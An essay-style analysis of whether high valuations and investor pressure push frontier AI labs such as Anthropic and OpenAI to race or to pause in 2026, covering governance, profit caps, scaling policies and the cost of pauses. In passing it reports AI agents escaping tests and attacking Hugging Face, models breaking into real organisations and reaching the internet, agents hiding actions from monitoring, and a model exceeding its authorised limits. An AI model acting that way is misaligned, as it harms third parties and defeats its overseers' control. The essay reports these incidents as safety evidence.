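Shareholders have very little formal power at Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company the founders own has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and the shares held mainly by business partners have no votes. The law also requires Anthropic's directors to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes giving public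 shareholders "zero voice" in how the company is run.

Investors who disliked a delay therefore couldn't dismiss the managers responsible. They could only sell their shares or refuse to buy more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit duties might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. But the shares sold for more than the company had first proposed, so strong demand outweighed any such discount.

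This arrangement protects the founders' freedom to go slowly or fast. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no cap.

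A cap on investors' returns shrinks the prize but leaves most retained value alone, so in principle it should make investors more patient. The size of the effect depends on the level of the cap. Suppose an investor's stake will be worth 20 if the lab survives without winning and 200 if it wins. The prize is the difference, 180, which is nine times the retained value of 20. A cap of 100 reduces the prize to 80, or four times retained value. That is still well above the ratio of about one half at which a company began to hurry in the earlier comparison of two speeds. A cap of 25 would reduce the prize to 5, a quarter of retained value, and make the investor prefer caution. A limit as high as 100 times the original investment probably did little to slow anyone down.

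The cap also left the organisation's total profits unchanged, since any excess would have gone to the non-profit. The non-profit's directors might have wanted those billions for good causes as much as shareholders wanted them for themselves.

The way the cap ended is better evidence of investors' influence. Reuters reported in September 2024 that a planned funding round, at a valuation of $150 billion, depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap. Investors who lacked the power to give orders could still set conditions for their money. Their insistence suggests that they took the possibility of colossal profits seriously, though several companies, not just one, could earn profits that large. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI moved faster as a result, because much else in the industry was changing in the same months.

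### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company says it needs as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

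*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that nobody is safer if one company stops and the rest carry on.

This is the clearest case of competition changing a lab's rules. It closely resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. But in that model, a lab that fears its rivals behaves the same as one that wants the prize, and the policy is also consistent with either motive. Anthropic's managers might have written it because falling behind would cost shareholders a fortune, or because they thought less careful companies would take over.

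After adopting the new policy, Anthropic still held back the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That is a substantial delay in this industry, but a profit-seeking owner should approve this kind of delay, because a thief who copied the model would take much of its commercial value.

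In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It did so after its models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its share offering by then, so the planned offering did not prevent the pause.

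Other conduct before the offering looked more commercial. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning customers that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic may have relaxed its safeguards to please customers before selling shares, or it may have got better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, which would reduce interruptions without reducing safety.

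In an amended version of the prospectus, Anthropic says it is considering another change to the policy, a rule that would keep people involved in developing AI even if the company could fully automate the work, according to Inc. Russia. Such a rule would be a real test of the pressure to go faster, because it would restrict the process that might give a lab a lasting lead.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

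OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. In July, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It later wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

By 18 August OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

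In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

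Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found further weaknesses during an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 11 days was long enough.

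Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its best model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Within two days, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI had cared only about impressing investors that month, it might have released the model.

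These decisions rule out the crudest version of the argument, that a lab chasing a higher valuation never stops, but they are weaker evidence against a more careful version. Each time, OpenAI acted after an incident or an alarming test, when carrying on would have been hard to defend to customers, regulators and its own staff. Businesses also have little use for an AI agent that exceeds its authority, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might have hurt the valuation more than shelving it. The decision to shelve it would have been much harder for a lab with nothing new to sell, but OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and selling well.

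### Altman's reason for waiting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a share offering in 2026, saying that with everything happening in safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. On 29 September he said he didn't want to "put additional pressure" on the company while it worked out how to make confident claims about safety (Raj 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

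Altman, the head of a frontier lab, was saying that public shareholders could make it harder to put safety first. This is some of the best direct testimony for the argument, though it also counts a little against it because Altman chose to avoid the pressure.

But OpenAI had other reasons to delay its public offering, some of which predated the attack on Hugging Face. The New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards going public in 2027. A major consideration was the performance of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped after its own offering and then tumbled. That month OpenAI also said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. In August Friar told employees that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if business was good enough.

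Safety concerns may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had nearly made already. Altman also said that waiting too long would be bad for the world. Delaying a public offering did not free OpenAI from investors, since it was asking private investors for $30 billion at the same time.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also racing for capital. When Anthropic filed to go public in June, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want to fund two such large offerings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In October OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale, two sources told Reuters. Anthropic raised about $105 billion, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI had raised about $15 billion by the latest report, half of what it first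 wanted. The analysts may have been right about going first, but the market had also turned against AI companies by then.

### What happened to the valuations

OpenAI's new investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, 47 per cent more than in March but 11 per cent less than it had sought. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the reduced ambitions to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on infrastructure, and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the American midterm elections, but doesn't mention the pauses.

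Estimates of Anthropic's value fell more steeply in the autumn, and part of that fall followed a 6.4 per cent drop in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. But Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion, fully diluted, at the end of its first day of trading.

Investors didn't obviously punish OpenAI for pausing. Its revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, during which it interrupted training more than once, and it told investors that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But a training pause affects the next model rather than the one already on sale, so any loss of customers might not appear until 2027. No one knows what valuation OpenAI would have achieved without the pauses, and Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it had paused some of its work too.

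The general fall in AI shares may be more revealing. After the Democrats won the midterms, Hindustan Times ran a headline blaming the fall on "fears of AI slowdown". A slowdown imposed on the whole American industry wouldn't put any American lab behind the others. If investors sold because they expected one, they were worried about slower growth, whether or not a single lab would win. They also evidently didn't expect a safer pace to make the labs more valuable, which is what happens in Gan's model.

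### The price of a pause

Perhaps the pauses cost so little that a company could afford them however much it wanted the prize. If investors require a return of 12 per cent a year, delaying all of a lab's future profits by 11 days lowers its value by about 0.34 per cent, or nearly $5 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. If the lab also loses ground to rivals at the rate in Gan's baseline, the cost is about 1 per cent, or $14 billion. These are large sums, but they are proportionally much smaller than the 13 per cent fall in Anthropic's shares between the opening and the close of their first day.

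On these figures, an 11-day pause pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing the whole company by between a third of a percentage point and one percentage point. If an accident would cost only a tenth of the company's value, the pause has to reduce the chance of that accident by ten times as much.

Recent accidents do not appear to have cost labs even a tenth of their value. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, yet by November investors valued OpenAI at far more than they had in the spring. Most of the visible damage was the delay to its research. A manager judging by 2026 alone might well conclude that labs lose little money from accidents and a lot from delay. The argument that high valuations push labs to go faster depends on managers believing this. But no lab has had an accident severe enough to ruin it, so the year's events are not evidence of how much such an accident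 would cost.

Managers say they take seriously the possibility of a disaster that would wipe out every lab. Altman said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", according to Financial Express. Suppose a lab's managers believed there was a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster. A six-month delay would cost about 5.5 per cent of the company's value in lost time, but even a shareholder who cared only about money should accept the delay if it cut the risk below about 4.8 per cent.

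One lab probably couldn't cut the risk that far alone. If three labs each contribute a third of the danger, a lab that made itself perfectly safe would reduce the risk only to 6.8 per cent, so it would lose money by waiting, even if its rivals gained no ground. If all three waited and the risk fell to 4 per cent, all three would gain. This is consistent with a June report in Semafor that both Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind thought a slower pace would be safer but said they couldn't slow down alone.

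In September Amodei and Altman both endorsed a slower pace for the industry. Even companies that wanted only profit would prefer a common limit to a dangerous race, provided the limit bound their rivals, so these endorsements don't prove that the two aren't racing for profit. OpenAI's conditions are better evidence of its motives. In the same month, it argued for international safety standards led by the United States, but said they should not act as licences or require approval before a release, according to Exame. It would accept shared rules more readily than rules that let someone else decide when it could sell a product.

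### Other reasons to hurry

Investors who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years will pay a lot for a share in a frontier lab, and lab leaders who expect the same will probably be in a hurry. Valuations and haste would then rise together without either causing the other. Anthropic's 2023 fundraising document fits this explanation well, because the company's sense of a deadline came before most of its funding.

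To separate the effect of valuations from the effect of beliefs about AI, a researcher would want a change in valuations unrelated to those beliefs, such as a fall caused by an unexpected rise in interest rates. The fall in November doesn't qualify, because it partly reflected beliefs about AI. Anthropic's listing allows a before-and-after comparison, but only for one company, in an industry where the technology changes every few months.

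The labs' leaders also have motives other than raising their companies' valuations. At a briefing about pauses in August, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. That urgency could come from scientific ambition or fear of foreign competitors as easily as from the pursuit of profit. President Trump has repeatedly said that he won't slow the technology down, so people at a lab that hurries can also feel that they are serving their country.

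Advertising funds most of Alphabet's spending, so it has less need to impress investors than other labs do. It still raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Exame reports that it spent more cash than it generated in the second quarter. A lab evidently doesn't need a trillion-dollar valuation based on hoped-for profits to race. But Alphabet has shareholders too, and it has already seen how they react when it appears to be losing.

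A high valuation could speed up the race even if all these other motives mattered more. A founder who wants to go fast purely out of scientific curiosity still needs someone to pay for the chips, and investors will pay for more of them when they expect enormous profits. The money Anthropic raised in November would pay its SpaceXAI bill of $3.1 billion a month for almost three years. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

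The same money could pay for more safety research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety, but it gives no figure for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In October, Anthropic said that safety work had used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That is close to the 5 per cent Gan assumes for racing labs, though a single week may not be typical and some safety work needs people more than chips. If Anthropic divides its new computing power the same way, other research will get about sixteen extra units for each one that goes to safety research.
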